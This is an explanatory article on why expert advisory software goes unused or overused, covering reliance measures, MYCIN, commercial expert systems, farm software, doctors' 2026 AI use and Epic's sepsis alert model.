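# Why Expert Advisory Software Goes Unused, and What That Implies for Calibrated Reliance on AI

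## What advisory software is and what it means to rely on it well

Advisory software makes recommendations or assessments but leaves the decision to a person. Examples include programs that suggest an antibiotic to a doctor or estimate a borrower's risk of default for a loan officer. An autopilot is not advisory software, because it flies the plane itself. Programmers have built advisory tools since the 1960s for hospitals, farms, businesses and government offices. Many gave good advice that their intended users ignored, while users of some others followed advice that was wrong. *Underuse* means not consulting the software, or rejecting its advice, when following it would have led to a better decision. *Overuse* means following the advice when the person's own judgement would have led to a better one.

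Early designers of medical advisory software thought their programs might eventually replace the clinician's decision-making, according to *Artificial intelligence‐based clinical decision support in modern medical physics*. The more modern aim is for clinician and program together to decide better than either would alone. Much of this section concerns what a person has to do to meet that demanding standard.

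### Kinds of advisory software

The main kinds of advisory software overlap in time, so any chronological order is rough. An *expert system* draws conclusions from rules that its builders wrote using human experts' knowledge. The rules have the form "if these findings, then this conclusion", and a component called the inference engine applies the ones that fit the case. MYCIN, a 1970s program for choosing antibiotics, attached numbers called certainty factors to its rules so it could reach graded conclusions, as *The Promises and Perils of Modelling Medical Reasoning* (1999) recounts.

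A *decision support system* helps a person work through a decision with data or models. The user enters assumptions and a model calculates the results, or the user searches company records for a pattern. Power's *A Brief History of Decision Support Systems* traces these systems to the mid-1960s and the term to 1971, so they are at least as old as expert systems. In one early trial, marketing and production managers used an on-screen model to plan the production of laundry equipment. Many of these systems make no specific recommendation, so it is hard to say what following them would mean.

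*Automatic alerts* run inside software that staff already have open, so nobody has to ask for the advice. The program compares entries with stored rules and shows a warning when one matches. The textbook chapter *Clinical Decision Support Systems* describes using such alerts to warn that a planned treatment is unsafe for a patient with a certain condition.

A *risk score* turns facts about a case into a number. A doctor can work out some scores on paper by adding points for findings such as age above a threshold, and the total corresponds to a known level of risk. *Interval Coded Scoring* lists several that hospitals use, among them CURB-65 for pneumonia. In a machine-learned score, an algorithm sets how much each fact counts by fitting the weights to past cases. With either kind, the user has to decide how high a risk warrants action.

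*Language-model assistants* generate advice as text, in reply to whatever the user types, using patterns learned from very large amounts of writing. Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* that the answer can be partly right, and that it can support two options at once or recommend none.

### Access, consultation and adherence

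*Access* to advisory software means that it is available to use. *Consultation* means that a person looks at its advice on the case at hand, and *adherence* means that they then act on it. Suppose doctors at a clinic open a diagnostic program for 30 of every 100 patients and follow its advice for 24 of those 30. Adherence is 80 percent among consultations, but the program has guided only 24 percent of decisions. Clearer wording might persuade doctors to follow the advice in the other six consultations, but it would not help with the 70 patients for whom nobody opened the program.

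Different obstacles arise at each step. According to *An overview of clinical decision support systems*, the clinical systems of the 1970s connected poorly with other systems and took up a lot of time. Both are reasons not to open a program, even if its advice is good. An alert appears without the user having to ask for it, but the user may still not read it.

Laboratory studies rarely test whether people will open advisory software, because the researcher shows participants the advice. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) explicitly assumes that the person always consults the AI's recommendation before deciding. Such experiments can help explain why people reject advice they have seen, but they reveal little about why people don't open the software.

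### Trust and reliance

*Reliance* is acting on the software's advice. *Trust* is a person's belief that the advice will serve them, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), place trust and reliance at different points in a chain. Beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour only if circumstances allow. An operator may trust a system and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that the effort outweighs the benefit.

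People also sometimes rely on advice from a source they do not trust. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) give the example of a client who does not trust a bank adviser but still decides that following the advice is the best option. In *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2024) hold that trust is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for reliance.

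People's ratings of their own reliance and trust only loosely match their behaviour. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of r = 0.425 between participants' ratings of their reliance and how often they followed the AI's recommendations, so the ratings account for about 18 percent of the variation in behaviour. They carry some information but are no substitute for observing what people do. Schemmer and colleagues found a sharper mismatch when they asked about 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine. Trust ratings were nearly identical with and without explanations of the AI's advice, at 4.40 and 4.45 on a seven-point scale. Yet participants who had started with a wrong answer switched to correct advice 39 percent of the time with explanations and 30 percent without. That difference was only borderline significant,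 but the trust ratings did not reflect it.

### Four outcomes, and how researchers measure them

A person who has seen a piece of advice can follow or reject it, and in either case the advice may be right or wrong. A rejection is also called an *override*. Parasuraman and Riley popularised the words "misuse" and "disuse" in *Humans and Automation* for failures that roughly match overuse and underuse.

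How often a person follows advice is a poor measure of how well they decide. Schoeffer and colleagues illustrate this with ten decisions and an AI system that is right in seven of them. Someone who follows the system seven times and overrides it three times can get all ten decisions right if they override it only when it is wrong, but gets only four right if all three overrides reject good advice.

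The four labels depend on hindsight, which people don't have when they decide. *Calibrated reliance* means following advice when it is more likely to be right than one's own judgement in that case, and not otherwise. A doctor who follows a program that is right nine times in ten, with no sign that this case is unusual, has relied on it well even if it turns out to be wrong. Guo and colleagues object to the usual definition of appropriate reliance (accept correct advice, reject incorrect advice) partly because it relies on hindsight, and so gives the same weight to a mistake when both options were about equally likely to be right as to a mistake when one was far more likely.

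Researchers have no settled way to measure how well people rely on advisory software. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments, 16 of which reported the accuracy of final decisions. Accuracy matters most in the end, but it alone cannot distinguish a person who weighs advice from one who accepts all the advice of a good program.

Eight of the experiments reported the *agreement fraction*, the share of final decisions that match the advice. This measure can't separate reliance from coincidence. If a doctor and a program would both conclude that a patient has pneumonia, the diagnosis matches the advice whether the doctor considered the advice carefully or never looked at the screen. Guo and colleagues therefore define the level of reliance as the probability that the final decision matches the AI's recommendation, given that the person's own judgement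 differed from it.

To find the disagreements, a researcher must know what the person would have decided alone. The standard method is to ask for an answer, show the advice and ask again. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) uses the *switch fraction*, which is how often people adopt the advice after initially disagreeing with it. For numerical estimates, researchers use the *weight of advice*, which is how far someone moves from their first answer toward the advice. Someone who guesses 40, sees advice of 60 and settles on 50 has moved half the distance, a weight of 0.5. Neither measure shows whether the change improved the answer.

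Schemmer and colleagues proposed a pair of measures that do:

- *Relative AI reliance*: among cases where the person began wrong and the advice was right, the share in which they switched.
- *Relative self-reliance*: among cases where the person began right and the advice was wrong, the share in which they kept their answer.

The two measures need to be read together. Without explanations, participants in the hotel-review experiment gave up a wrong answer for correct advice 30 percent of the time and kept a correct answer against wrong advice 72 percent of the time. Schemmer and colleagues take the 72 percent as a sign that people could recognise wrong advice. But participants gave up correct answers 28 percent of the time, almost as often as they gave up wrong ones, so they mostly kept their first answer whether or not it was right. The experiment used equal numbers of correct and incorrect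 recommendations, from a system with 86 percent accuracy overall, so these rates may not carry over to ordinary use of the same system.

Splitting results this way also reveals problems that an overall average can hide. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), explanations raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points, but participants overrode wrong advice only 40 percent of the time without explanations and 38 percent with them.

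Asking people for a judgement both before and after they see advice has drawbacks. Schoeffer and colleagues note that many real decisions include no independent first judgement, and that people may cling to a first guess once they have stated it. Because participants must think for themselves first, the method may also understate automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output instead of checking for oneself.

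The method starts to break down with language-model assistants, since there may be no single recommendation and no single moment of decision. Ibrahim and colleagues ask how to classify a user who accepts an assistant's argument but not its conclusion. An assistant can also influence how a user frames a question before the user has any answer to record. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest comparing drafts with finished texts, tracking whether users check sources, and looking at whether users achieved what they wanted. The last measure again judges reliance in hindsight, so a person who relied sensibly but was unlucky would count as having relied too much.

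### A worked example

Suppose the software and a person working alone each judge the same 1,000 yes-or-no cases. The software is right in 900 and the person in 800. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so the person is just as likely to be wrong when the software is right as when it is wrong. Both are then right in 720 cases (0.9 × 0.8 × 1,000), only the software in 180, only the person in 80, and neither in 20.

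With only two possible answers, the two agree in the 720 cases and also in the 20 where both are wrong. Nothing the person does about the advice changes those 740, provided they stay with an answer that the software shares. Everything depends on the other 260. Let *a* be the share of the 180 in which the person follows the software, and *b* the share of the 80. Then:

correct decisions = 720 + 180*a* + 80(1 − *b*)

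Here *a* is the relative AI reliance of Schemmer and colleagues, and 1 − *b* is their relative self-reliance.

| How the person handles disagreements | *a* | *b* | Follows software (of 260) | Matches software (of 1,000) | Correct decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never follows | 0 | 0 | 0 | 740 | 800 |
| Follows half, indiscriminately | 0.5 | 0.5 | 130 | 870 | 850 |
| Follows three quarters, indiscriminately | 0.75 | 0.75 | 195 | 935 | 875 |
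| Follows mostly when it is right | 0.9 | 0.4 | 194 | 934 | 930 |
| Always follows | 1 | 1 | 260 | 1,000 | 900 |
| Follows only when it is right | 1 | 0 | 180 | 920 | 980 |

A person who tosses a coin at every disagreement gets 850 right, which is better than working alone but 50 fewer than always following the software. The person with *a* = 0.9 and *b* = 0.4 gets 930, which is better than either the person or the software alone. This person makes 55 more correct decisions per thousand than the person in the row above, although the two follow the software almost equally often and a researcher with only the agreement fraction could not tell them apart. Telling good advice from bad matters more here than the overall level of reliance. The top row shows that people can also agree with the software without relying on it, since someone who has never opened the program still matches it in 740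 cases.

Under the formula, a person beats 900 only if they gain more by rejecting wrong advice than they lose by rejecting right advice, so 80(1 − *b*) must exceed 180(1 − *a*). They have to override wrong advice at more than 2.25 times the rate at which they override right advice. Someone who can't tell which advice is wrong should follow the software every time, because it is right in 180 of the 260 disagreements, or 69 percent.

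The number of correct decisions also depends on how often people consult the program. If the person with 930 correct decisions opens it in only 300 cases, chosen without regard to difficulty, their gain over working alone falls from 130 to 39. They finish with 839 correct decisions, fewer than the coin-tosser who consults the program in every case.

Independence is a generous assumption, because hard cases are often hard for everyone. If the software failed only where the person also failed, overriding it could never help, and always following it would be the best policy, at 900.

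Guo and colleagues have built the same distinction into a method for reanalysing experiments. They calculate the score of an ideal decision-maker with the same information as the participants, and then the score of an ideal one who must follow the AI exactly as often as the participants did. The gap between those two scores is the loss from relying too much or too little. The gap between the second score and the participants' actual score is the loss from following the AI on the wrong occasions. In an experiment with questions from the American law school admission test, participants followed the AI more than was optimal, but this lowered their scores very little. Their large losses came from accepting its answers on the wrong questions. Guo and colleagues estimated the ideal score from the experiment's own data, which tends to overstate it, but a more cautious estimate led them to the same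 conclusions. In another experiment they reanalysed, also on deceptive hotel reviews, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal combination of the two would have scored only slightly higher than always following the AI.

The proposed causes of underuse and overuse affect different parts of this calculation. The advice may be less useful in practice than its accuracy suggests, in which case ignoring it can be correct. People may also trust the software too little or too much. Algorithm aversion, a preference for human judgement over an algorithm known to perform better, lowers both *a* and *b*, while automation bias raises both. Designers add explanations to try to widen the gap between *a* and *b*. Software that appears at the wrong moment or requires too much typing loses users before they see any advice. Incentives, liability and reputation can make an error more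 or less harmful to the decision-maker than to the patient or client. Some decision-makers never use the software themselves but hear of its advice through an *intermediary*, a person who interprets it, filters it or vouches for it.

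## The record of use and disuse since the 1970s

People have complained about unused advisory software almost since it first appeared, but few have counted how often it goes unused. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits (1987), in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine*, wrote that few programs, if any, were then acting as consultants to doctors, after some twenty years of research on computer-aided diagnosis. They had worked on such programs themselves, but this was their expert opinion, not a count. Researchers on business and farm software have produced some numbers, though how reliable each one is depends on whom they asked.

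### MYCIN

Researchers at Stanford University designed MYCIN to advise doctors on antibiotics, first for blood infections and later for meningitis. Doctors often have to treat these infections before a laboratory has identified the organism, so MYCIN worked out which organisms were likely or dangerous enough to treat, then recommended drugs that would work against them and suit the patient. To test a possible conclusion, MYCIN looked up the rules that could support it and prompted the doctor for the facts those rules required.

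*An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) compared the program with human prescribers on ten cases of meningitis. A physician who did not know how MYCIN worked picked difficult cases, including bacterial, viral, fungal and tuberculous infections, from a county hospital's records. Five infectious-disease specialists on the Stanford faculty, a postdoctoral fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries that went into MYCIN. They had no time limit and could use any reference book. Their eight plans, MYCIN's plan and the treatment the patient had actually received made ten plans for each case.

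Eight meningitis specialists from other institutions then judged the plans, without knowing who had written them or that one came from a computer. Each judge first made their own recommendation, then rated every plan as equivalent to it, an acceptable alternative, or not acceptable. The first two ratings counted as acceptable.

| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Cases where most judges accepted the plan (of 10) | Cases where the plan missed a treatable organism |
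|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 (65%) | 7 | 0 |
| Highest-rated faculty member | 50 (62.5%) | 5 | 1 |
| Treatment actually given | 46 (57.5%) | 7 | 0 |
| Resident | 36 (45%) | 3 | 1 |
| Lowest-rated faculty member | 34 (42.5%) | 3 | 0 |
| Medical student | 24 (30%) | 1 | 3 |

MYCIN scored higher than every human prescriber, but only two ratings higher than the best faculty member, so the safest conclusion is that it prescribed about as well as specialists. The 65 percent figure measures agreement with experts who often disagreed among themselves. In a case of meningococcal meningitis, MYCIN prescribed penicillin, as did four of the judges. The other four preferred penicillin with a second drug and rated MYCIN's plan unacceptable.

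MYCIN's advantage over the care that patients had actually received was modest. The hospital's doctors had also covered every treatable organism, although in six of the ten cases they gave two or three drugs where one or none would have been enough. The judges compared MYCIN's prescriptions with doctors', and no one in the experiment used the program as an adviser. The results therefore can't show whether a doctor with MYCIN would have decided better than either alone, or would have opened the program at all.

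Shortliffe, van Melle and colleagues (1976) had written that routine use would require further evaluation of MYCIN's reliability and effectiveness. By the time Yu and colleagues published their evaluation, the team had already given up on using MYCIN in the hospital. The builders write in *Major Lessons from This Work*, the last chapter of the 1984 book on the project edited by Bruce Buchanan and Edward Shortliffe, that they had meant to test MYCIN on the wards but never did. They retired its infectious-disease rules in 1978, so doctors on the wards never had the chance to follow or ignore its advice.

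The usual explanations for MYCIN's disuse are that it demanded too much typing, that hospitals lacked suitable computers and that doctors feared legal liability. Its builders confirm the first two. A consultation took 50 or 60 typed answers, and more as the team added rules. Doctors could not volunteer the facts they thought important and had to wait for the right question. They also had to type in information already stored on other computers in the building. The builders concluded that doctors would rather phone a specialist, but no ward trial tested this prediction.

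MYCIN ran only on the kind of machine that computer science laboratories had, and the team did not want to rewrite such a large program for smaller machines. Cheaper machines had appeared by 1984, but the team still thought them too expensive for a program that covered so few infections.

The evidence that liability kept MYCIN out of use is much weaker. Its builders bring up the law to explain why doctors need reasons along with advice, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why it is appropriate may be negligent. MYCIN could give those reasons by displaying its rules. But the builders say hospitals did not use it because of its cost, narrow scope and awkward interface. Yu and colleagues mention legal implications only as one of several open questions.

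The team also struggled to fund the medical side of the project. Government agencies with clinical aims wanted a finished program that they could send to hospitals. Other agencies accepted that research remained to be done, but the team could not persuade them to pay for both the medical and the computing work. After three years of support from the National Institutes of Health, only the computing research won further grants, and by 1977 the project's medical collaborators were moving on. The nearest doctors worked at a teaching hospital and might not need or want help with antibiotics, so the team was designing for doctors elsewhere whom it did not meet from day to day.

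MYCIN's history is therefore poor evidence that doctors reject good advice. It is better evidence against the belief, which its builders admit they started with, that others will adopt any program that solves an important problem well. Their next program, ONCOCIN, advised on cancer treatment. They chose that field partly because doctors there already recorded patients' data on a standard sheet that the program could imitate, and they report that doctors used ONCOCIN.

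MYCIN's software outlasted its medical rules. The team removed the rules and released the rest as EMYCIN, a general program to which others could add knowledge of their own fields. Wyatt credits its release with encouraging universities and companies to experiment with expert systems in the early 1980s.

### Commercial expert systems

Many companies could afford the computers that hospital wards lacked. According to a 1985–86 museum display preserved by the Computer History Museum, industry was using several hundred expert systems for tasks as varied as canning soup and planning space missions. The display gave no source for the number.

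Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, surveyed by telephone an important subset of the commercial applications in a catalogue compiled in 1987. By 1992 most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned, while about a third were still thriving. Many of these systems were short-lived for reasons other than technical or economic failure. The main causes Gill identified were that users did not accept the system, developers left, the move from development to maintenance went badly, or the company's priorities changed.

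Only the first of these causes involves users rejecting the software. An expert system needs someone to keep its rules up to date, and if that person leaves, the advice can get worse until ignoring it is reasonable. Gill's figure for disuse combines systems that users rejected with systems that companies stopped maintaining, so it doesn't measure the share of users who refused good advice.

Other surveys from the period are far more positive. *A Survey of Operational Expert Systems in Business (1980–1993)* found published records of 440 expert systems in use and concluded that they had become indispensable to effective management. However, companies are more likely to publish successes than failures, and a paper shows only that a system was running when the paper was written. Some of the 440 could be among the systems that Gill found abandoned a few years later.

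*Expert Systems in Production and Operations Management* reports a survey of 74 knowledge engineers, the specialists who turn human experts' knowledge into programmed rules. They rated the benefits of the kind of system they built for a living. A company that had given up on expert systems might have had no knowledge engineer left to survey.

Market estimates had a similar weakness. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990), written by a trade newsletter's staff, describes its method as "less than scientific". The method included asking vendors about their own sales and customers. Sales figures also include software that buyers never used.

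d'Agapeyeff and Hawkins, in *Expert systems in UK business*, are unusually frank about their sample. They approached 15 organisations that they expected to have interesting experience, and left out all banks because banks did not seem ready to talk. Even in this favourable group, the most experienced companies had only 8 to 12 systems in operation, and some famous names in the field had yet to put one into use. But secrecy may also have hidden successes. The closer a project came to giving its owner a competitive advantage, the less the owner would reveal about it.

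Gill's sample also has problems. A catalogue from 1987 probably favours projects that somebody had publicised, and many of those were early experiments. Abandoned systems are also harder to trace by telephone than working ones, which would make survival look more common than it was. A similar follow-up of ordinary business software would help show whether expert systems fared unusually badly. Still, the claim that most early commercial systems were out of use within about five years is the best supported of these figures, because Gill followed particular systems over time, and a count of working systems cannot show how many others had stopped.

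Some of the technology survived under other names. In a discussion recorded as the Computer History Museum's *AI* (2018), industry pioneers considered how existing products and services had absorbed expert systems, for example as "business rules" inside ordinary company software. A company could therefore have shut down its expert system but kept part of the reasoning.

### Farm software

Farmers' use of decision support systems did not grow along with their ownership of computers, which suggests that a lack of computers was not the main obstacle. *Probing the enigma of the decision support system for farmers* (McCown, Hochman and Carberry, 2002) reports that most farmers in industrialised countries had computers by 2002, including 75 percent of Australian grain growers, and could choose from hundreds of affordable packages. For much of the previous 25 years, it had seemed only a matter of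 time before such packages became standard tools on family farms.

*Wither Agricultural DSS?*, by Matthews, Schwarz and colleagues, gives an actual rate of use, though for a different group. The team had built land-use planning software in Scotland and wanted to know whether they could sell it, so they commissioned a postal survey, completed in early 1999. The questionnaire went to 175 land agents, rural estates, local authorities and other organisations, and about 61 replied. Three of them, or 5 percent, used decision support software, while 95 percent used personal judgement, 44 percent spreadsheets and 34 percent computer mapping software.

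The sample is small, and few of the respondents were ordinary farmers, because the team did not expect to make money from selling to individual farms. People interested in software may also have been more likely to reply, in which case 5 percent is too high. The survey is still useful because it shows what people were doing instead. They used computers for spreadsheets and maps, and 34 percent paid for outside services, nearly always from specialist consultants, so they were not avoiding computers or advice.

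About nine in ten of the land managers were fairly or very satisfied with the tools and resources they already had, and 30 percent said that the benefits of the proposed software would not be significant enough. Most of those who named a price would pay between £500 and £1,000, far less than they would pay a consultant. Most had never used such a system, and none reported trying one and abandoning it, unlike the companies Gill studied, which had started using expert systems and then stopped.

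Matthews and colleagues attribute the low rate of use partly to a lack of credibility and partly to a reluctance to give up control over decisions. They point out that programs for planning animal feed and keeping accounts, which let farmers take over work they previously left to feed merchants or bookkeepers, did relatively well. This explanation fits the popularity of spreadsheets, but the questionnaire did not test it directly. The high level of satisfaction suggests a simpler possibility, that many respondents saw no problem for the software to solve.

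### Managers and their models

The complaint is older than MYCIN. John Little, a researcher at MIT, set out in *Models and Managers* (1970) what a mathematical model of a business would need if managers were to use it. In *Comments on "Models and Managers"* (2004), he recalled that he had written the paper as a protest and had opened it by saying that managers "practically never use" such models. He had direct experience of the problem from building marketing models with several large companies, but he was not reporting a survey.

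Little saw four obstacles, three of them faults in the models. Many models left out the things a manager could control. Good data for setting their parameters was even harder to find than a good model, and most models omitted something critical to the decision. The fourth was that managers tended to reject models they did not understand and fall back on much simpler reasoning, often about one variable at a time. Little proposed building models that were simple, easy to control and hard to get absurd answers from, and that used managers' own estimates where there was no data.

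It is hard to tell from a record of disuse whether managers were losing anything. The American management scholar C. Jackson Grayson Jr. wrote in 1973 that he had explicitly used none of the tools of management science and did not think he would have done better with them. *Managers without Management Science?* asked in response how he could know. A manager who never consults a model does not find out what it would have recommended, so neither Grayson nor his critic could settle the point from Grayson's experience.

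By 2004 Little believed that more managers than ever were using models, and that many of them did not realise it. Supermarket checkouts were producing vast amounts of sales data, which specialist companies ran through models to estimate, for example, how strongly sales responded to price. Managers who used these estimates tended to think of them simply as data, and the people who operated the systems were mostly analysts. A survey asking managers whether they used decision models would therefore have understated how much models influenced them.

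In some tasks, automation also spread faster than advisory software. Marshall Fisher, who built models for logistics and scheduling, told Little that complex models had worked well as automated systems that planned deliveries overnight. Most of his failures came from giving the same kind of model to managers, who would not act on recommendations they did not understand.

### Doctors and AI assistants in 2026

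Many American doctors now say they use AI. The American Medical Association (AMA) surveyed 1,692 physicians in January and February for its *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026). According to its announcement of the results (AMA, 2026), 81 percent used AI in their practices, up from 38 percent in 2023. The average number of uses per doctor rose from 1.1 to 2.3.

Much of this is not advice. The most common uses included documenting patients' care, and a program that drafts a doctor's notes does not recommend anything. The closest match to the older advisory programs is AI that summarises research and standards of care. Fierce Healthcare's *AMA* (2026) reports that 39 percent of the doctors used it, 26 percentage points more than in the previous survey, but most were still not using AI in this way at the start of the year. Participation was voluntary, according to The ASCO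 Post's *AMA Survey Finds Rapid Growth in Physician AI Adoption* (2026), so doctors who like AI may have been more likely to take part.

More recent reports suggest that use has kept growing. *Despite concerns, AI becomes daily fixture in physician workflows* (Vaidya, 2026) describes a survey published in November in which many physicians used AI to review medical literature and make clinical decisions, despite concerns about its accuracy. *Study* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes an October article in the Harvard Gazette, puts the number of doctors using AI at 556,200 and adds that many ask it questions outside their expertise. This count doesn't measure what share of doctors use AI or how often they act on its answers.

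Doctors, at least, now consult advisory software. One plausible reason is that language-model assistants avoid several of the problems MYCIN's builders described. They run on ordinary computers and phones and cover far more than the two kinds of infection MYCIN handled. A doctor can also type a question in a sentence or two and include whatever facts seem important, whereas MYCIN's users had to answer dozens of questions in the order the program set.

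How to interpret these numbers depends on who chose the tool. A doctor who opens a general assistant decides which cases to ask about and can stop using it at any time, so regular use suggests that the doctor finds it worth the effort, though not that its answers are right. When a hospital installs a tool, managers choose it and may also decide when it appears. An alert can reach every doctor in the building, so the number who "use" it may show little more than how many doctors have access.

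The two kinds of use also leave different records. A hospital can log each recommendation from an installed tool and compare it with what the doctor did, which makes disuse easy to see. If a doctor consults a general assistant on a personal phone, the hospital may not know. It also won't have a record of the cases in which the assistant would have helped but the doctor felt confident enough not to ask. Doctors can therefore make heavy voluntary use of an assistant and still underuse it a good deal.

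Overuse may be the greater concern when doctors ask about subjects they do not know well. Yu and colleagues expected MYCIN to be most valuable to doctors with limited experience of a particular infection, and doctors who consult an assistant outside their expertise are in a similar position. They have the most to gain from a correct answer but are less able to spot a wrong one.

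## When ignoring the advice is the right decision

The simplest explanation for unused advisory software is that its advice was often not worth the time. Checking a warning takes minutes that a doctor could spend on another patient, and treating someone for a disease they do not have can harm them. A doctor who skips a warning because similar warnings have nearly always been false may be making the right decision. Researchers cannot tell whether doctors use the software too little unless they know how useful its advice was.

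### The rule for acting on a warning

Suppose that acting on a warning costs *C* whether or not the warning is true, and brings a benefit *B* if it is true. If *p* is the probability that the warning is true, acting gains *pB* on average and costs *C*. It is worthwhile when

*pB* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*B*.

Say a nurse needs ten minutes to check a patient after an alert, and catching a real case is worth 200 minutes of the nurse's time. Then *C*/*B* is 0.05, and the nurse should check if more than 5 percent of alerts are true. If catching a case were worth 50 minutes, the threshold would be 20 percent, and the nurse should ignore the alerts if only 10 percent are true.

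Medicine has had a version of this rule since *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), by the physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer. *The threshold model revisited* sets out their reasoning. Let *U*₁ be the value of treating a patient who has the disease, *U*₂ of treating one who does not, *U*₃ of leaving a sick patient untreated and *U*₄ of leaving a healthy one untreated. Treatment is then worth *pU*₁ + (1 − *p*)*U*₂ on average, and no treatment is worth *pU*₃ + (1 − *p*)*U*₄. The two are equal when

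*p* = (*U*₄ − *U*₂) / [(*U*₄ − *U*₂) + (*U*₁ − *U*₃)].

The difference *U*₄ − *U*₂ is the loss from treating a healthy person, and *U*₁ − *U*₃ is the gain from treating a sick one. *Decision curve analysis revisited* writes the same threshold as *L*/(*L* + *P*), for loss and profit. This equals *C*/*B* because the loss is the cost of acting and the profit is the benefit minus that cost. As *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* explains, a doctor who starts treating at a 5 percent risk therefore regards an untreated case as 19 times worse than an unnecessary treatment. Doctors and patients weigh these harms differently, so two of them can reasonably respond differently to the same warning.

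The threshold also depends on the action being considered. Pauker and Kassirer derived one threshold for ordering a test and a higher one for treating without a test. A 10 percent chance of infection might justify a blood test but not a course of strong antibiotics. If software recommends the antibiotics and the doctor orders the test, a log would record an override even though the doctor had applied the thresholds correctly.

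### Why warnings about rare conditions are mostly false

The probability that a warning is true depends on how common the condition is as well as on the quality of the software. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the condition whom the software flags. *Specificity* is the share of people without it whom the software leaves unflagged. The share of warnings that are true is the *positive predictive value*, which is the *p* in the rule above:

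positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) / [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (Von Felten, Schöning and colleagues, 2025) uses breast cancer screening to illustrate *base-rate neglect*, which means giving too little weight to how common something is. If 1 percent of the women screened have cancer, and mammograms have 80 percent sensitivity and 90 percent specificity, then screening 1,000 women correctly flags 8 of the 10 with cancer and wrongly flags 99 of the 990 without it. Only 8 of the 107 women with positive results, about 7 percent, have cancer. Physicians asked for this percentage often give the sensitivity, 80 percent, instead.

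### Epic's sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a company whose patient-record software many American hospitals use, released a model in 2018 that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. Hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021) then compared its scores with what happened in 38,455 stays at the University of Michigan's hospitals. With an alert at a score of 6 or higher, which was within Epic's recommended range, the counts were:

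| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

Sepsis occurred in about 7 percent of stays. The model flagged 33 percent of those stays and left 83 percent of the others unflagged. Only 843 of the 6,971 alerts were true, roughly one in eight. With the same sensitivity and specificity, about one alert in three would be true on a ward where 20 percent of patients developed sepsis, and one in 52 where 1 percent did.

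By the rule, responding to one of these alerts was worthwhile if the benefit from a true alert was more than about eight times the effort of responding. A quick look at a patient who might be dying easily passes that test. However, doctors had already recognised many of the 843 patients whom the model correctly flagged. Only 183 of them had not received antibiotics in good time, so about one alert in 38 was for a patient with sepsis whose treatment was late. If each check took ten minutes, staff would have spent more than six hours finding each such patient.

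Six hours may still be worth it for a chance to save a life. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic responded that its model would probably have identified those 183 patients. The company also said that the study's low alert threshold suited a rapid response team that wanted to flag many possible cases, and that doctors and nurses on the wards should have a higher one. That fits the rule, since a team whose job is to check patients loses less by checking one more. But with a higher threshold, the model would have caught even fewer than a third of the cases. A busy ward doctor had good reason to give these alerts little weight, although a hospital with staff to spare might still have found them useful.

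The model may also have repeated what doctors already suspected, in which case its advice would have little value even when correct. Its inputs included antibiotic orders, which doctors place when they think a patient has an infection. When Jenna Wiens and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2024 on data from before anyone had ordered a blood culture, its accuracy fell to around 53 percent, according to HealthITAnalytics.

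Hospitals could not have learned this from the developer's own figures. A standard measure of such models is the *area under the curve*, the probability that a model scores a patient who develops the condition higher than one who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model 1. Epic reported 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) pooled independent results from 11 sites and found 0.65. Epic's models for readmission and end-of-life care also did worse in other hospitals than the company had reported, though its model of general deterioration did about as well.

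### What has changed in the sepsis model

Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses a different statistical method, and hospitals can adjust it to their own patients' records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 visits and stays at four health systems, with the alert threshold set at each site to catch 60 percent of sepsis cases. Between 13 and 26 percent of the patients it flagged developed sepsis, compared with 7 to 14 percent for the old version at the same sensitivity. Depending on the site, its true alerts came a median of 1.4 to 7.1 hours before doctors showed signs of recognising sepsis, so more of them could have helped.

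At Michigan, the new version caught 60 percent of sepsis cases with a specificity of 83 percent, the same as in the 2021 study. Thirteen percent of its alerts were true, compared with 12 percent before. The comparison is rough, because the two studies defined sepsis differently and the newer one left out patients who became septic in the first hour before a blood count was available. Still, a Michigan doctor who sees an alert from the new version has little more reason to believe it than before, even though the model misses far fewer patients. At MetroHealth in Cleveland, sepsis was less than half as common, but one in five alerts was true because the model wrongly flagged only 4 percent of patients without sepsis. When a condition is rare, reducing false alarms makes each alert more credible than catching additional cases does.

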